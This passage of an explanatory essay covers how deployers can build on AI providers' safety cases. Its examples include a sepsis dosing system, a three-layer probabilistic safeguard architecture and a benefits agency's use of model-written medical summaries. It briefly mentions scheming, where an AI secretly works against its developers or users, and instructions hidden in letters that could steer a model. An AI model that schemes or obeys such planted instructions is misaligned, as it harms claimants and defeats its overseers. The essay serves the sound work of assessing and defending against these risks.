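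The main benefit is traceability, which lets an assessor trace a possible harm to the technical requirement that addresses it. Habli and colleagues describe an AI system that recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in the dose of one drug can cause serious harm, and the system recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The developers reduced this to 8% by penalising these changes in training. That was still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the developers could connect a clinical danger to a specific change in the model.

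The benefits agency can't retrain a hosted model, but it can trace wrongful refusals to omitted facts and then change its instructions, choose another model or ask the provider for help. The chain of evidence therefore depends on the provider at the point where the York example was strongest. Habli and colleagues also say that safety arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies.

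### Can the probabilities be combined?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, a position paper by Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (May 2026), tries to quantify such a chain. It argues that no single safeguard can make an AI agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. In its example, a robot visits residents of a care home. The first layer checks the robot's plan against permissions and policies before it starts. The second checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements and stops it when somebody steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption that the next layer needs.

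Suppose the three guarantees hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. The probability that all three hold depends on how the failures overlap:

| What the assessor knows or assumes | Probability that all three hold |
|---|---|
| Only the three rates, in the worst case | 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77 |
| The failures are independent | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.787 |
| Only the three rates, in the best case | 0.90 |
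| How each layer does on plans that passed the earlier ones | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.857 |

In the worst case, no two layers fail on the same plan, so the failure rates add up to 23%. In the best case, all the failures fall within the same 10% of plans. The probabilities can therefore be combined without assuming that the layers fail independently, but the result may be only a range.

Overlapping failures help here because every layer has to work, and a plan that fails at two layers is no more unsafe than one that fails at one. Overlap hurts when the layers are backups for each other, such as two filters checking the same request, because harm occurs only if both fail. An assessor needs to know which arrangement applies before combining any rates.

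The paper also makes an error in its formula for a tighter minimum, which uses how often each pair of layers fails together. The formula gives a maximum, because a plan that fails in all three layers is subtracted three times and added back three times, and so is counted as safe. In the paper's example, the formula gives 0.830, but the exact answer from the same figures is 0.826. A valid minimum would be 0.81. The 0.857 in the last row of the table rests on different assumptions about how often failures coincide, so it doesn't describe the same case as the 0.826.

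The method in the last row is still sound, and it has a practical lesson for the benefits agency. Each stage has to be tested on what the previous stage really lets through. The agency's estimate of 250 wrongful refusals assumed that officers notice half of the omissions. If it measures this by removing facts that its testers choose, it may get too good a result, because officers and models may overlook the same obscure details. If officers noticed none of the real omissions, the number would be

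100,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.25 = 500

The agency should therefore test officers with facts that the model has actually left out of earlier summaries.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate all these probabilities reliably for AI agents, partly because each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. After a model update, the structure of the argument stays the same, but the probabilities have to be measured again. They would also like guarantees to weaken gradually when a setting departs slightly from the assumptions. That requires measuring how far apart two situations are, and no such measure yet exists for the meaning of language. Their claim that three layers are the minimum also depends on the agent moving through the world, which a tool that only writes summaries doesn't do.

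### The claims behind one use

For the disability summaries, the agency could divide the main claims like this:

| Claim | Who can support it | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't read medical files on the platform | Provider | A new host or connected tool, or a breach |
| The service is running the model and filters that the provider tested | Provider | Any update |
| Instructions hidden in letters rarely affect the model | Provider, for the attacks it tested | A new model, attack method or tool permission |
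| Every page reaches the model in readable form | Agency | New scanning software or a new type of document |
| At most 1.2% of summaries omit an important fact | Agency | A change to the model, instructions or files |
| Officers notice at least half of the omissions at their normal pace | Agency | A higher daily target, new staff or a new screen layout |
| Appeals staff decide without the summary | Agency | Any use of summaries in appeals |
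| This particular summary is complete | Neither, unless somebody reads the file | Every new claim |
| The file contains every relevant letter | Neither | A missing letter that turns up later |
| The next model will be at least as good | Neither, until it is available | Its release, which makes the claim testable |

The agency has to plan for the last three uncertainties, because listing them as assumptions doesn't remove them. For example, it can let claimants submit missing letters, and it can reopen old decisions when it discovers a fault.

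The claim about readable pages is easy to overlook because it concerns neither the model nor the officer. Scanning software might drop a handwritten note from the margin before the model receives the file. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) points out that evaluators generally examine models or finished applications but miss the components between them and how those components interact.

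### What providers would have to disclose

A deployer can't check assumptions that the provider hasn't published. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers of the most advanced models do not currently give customers a component safety case for the model that they could build into their own safety cases.

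They used a role-play to test what happens without one. A fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people, and its chief executive wants to use Google's Gemini 2.5. The team tried to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers or users. They had serious doubts about its relevance to RobotCorp and raised objections that they could not resolve.

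In response, the team narrowed the proposal from general use across the company to a coding agent for product developers, and added controls around the agent. Even then, they changed the decision from whether to deploy it to whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The exercise shows that a customer can learn something useful from a safety case that doesn't fit its use. It can't show how often published safety cases would fail, because it lasted 12 weeks and involved no real company or test data.

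A provider that wanted customers to reuse its evidence would have to identify the exact configuration it tested, including the filters and fixed instructions. It would also have to state its assumptions so that customers can check them, say what customers must do themselves, describe known failures, and announce which claims need to be reassessed after each update. Some of this information could help attackers, especially details of how to get past a filter. The provider could share those details confidentially with large customers or an independent assessor, and publish the rest.

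### Capabilities added outside the model

Better disclosure about the model would still not cover what deployers add to it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to make a system more capable without improving the underlying model. A deployer can use more computing power for each answer, add tools and other software, or connect the model to restricted data or equipment. In one of the paper's examples, extra computing power let a small model, Qwen3-4B, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

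A provider's claim that its model can't do something dangerous depends on what its testers gave the model access to. If a benefits agency connected an assistant built on the model to its full database, a dishonest employee might be able to find every claimant who lives alone and has memory problems. The provider could not have tested for this risk without the database.

Goemans and colleagues want governance to cover the model and the systems, organisations, agents and cloud services around it. They also recommend that developers explain the purpose and limits of their tests to the companies that build on their models. They discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what any added software can achieve. They accept that rules for models remain necessary, but argue that more people can reach dangerous capabilities as ordinary models improve.

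Nine of the eleven researchers work for Google DeepMind, which might benefit if responsibility moved from model developers to their customers. However, the researchers don't propose that every customer do advanced safety testing, and they note that most systems built on these models add little new capability. The agency's read-only summaries would probably add little, but access to the full database would be a good reason to reassess that.

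### Does reuse invite false confidence?

The main objection is that an impressive document from the provider may stop people thinking about their own use. Šljivo and colleagues warn that unsystematic reuse of safety evidence has proved dangerous, because what matters for safety in one system may not matter in another. Habli and colleagues cite the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which highlighted how a safety case can become a paper exercise. They also acknowledge critics who say there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

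*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates because the field lacks a common structure. The templates could save a small agency a lot of work, but they also make it easier to fill in an argument without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues have the same worry about AI-written documents that look coherent. They propose that the decision-maker, without help from AI, explain the case, challenge it and predict what would happen if something changed. The decision-maker would also record what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The team designed tests for this but has not yet tried them on decision-makers.

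Organisations already rely on platform evidence, usually without stating any conditions. For example, a Pentagon official cited a security authorisation when asked about staff-built agents. A written list of assumptions would have shown that the authorisation didn't answer the question. But such a list works only if somebody has the authority to reject a use when an assumption lacks evidence, and if the organisation treats an unchecked assumption as false.

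An agency should also keep testing the whole process, from the original medical file to the officer's decision, which can expose assumptions that nobody thought to write down. If the separate claims imply that 1% of summaries omit an important fact, but a large test shows that 4% do, at least one claim is wrong, even if the agency doesn't yet know which.
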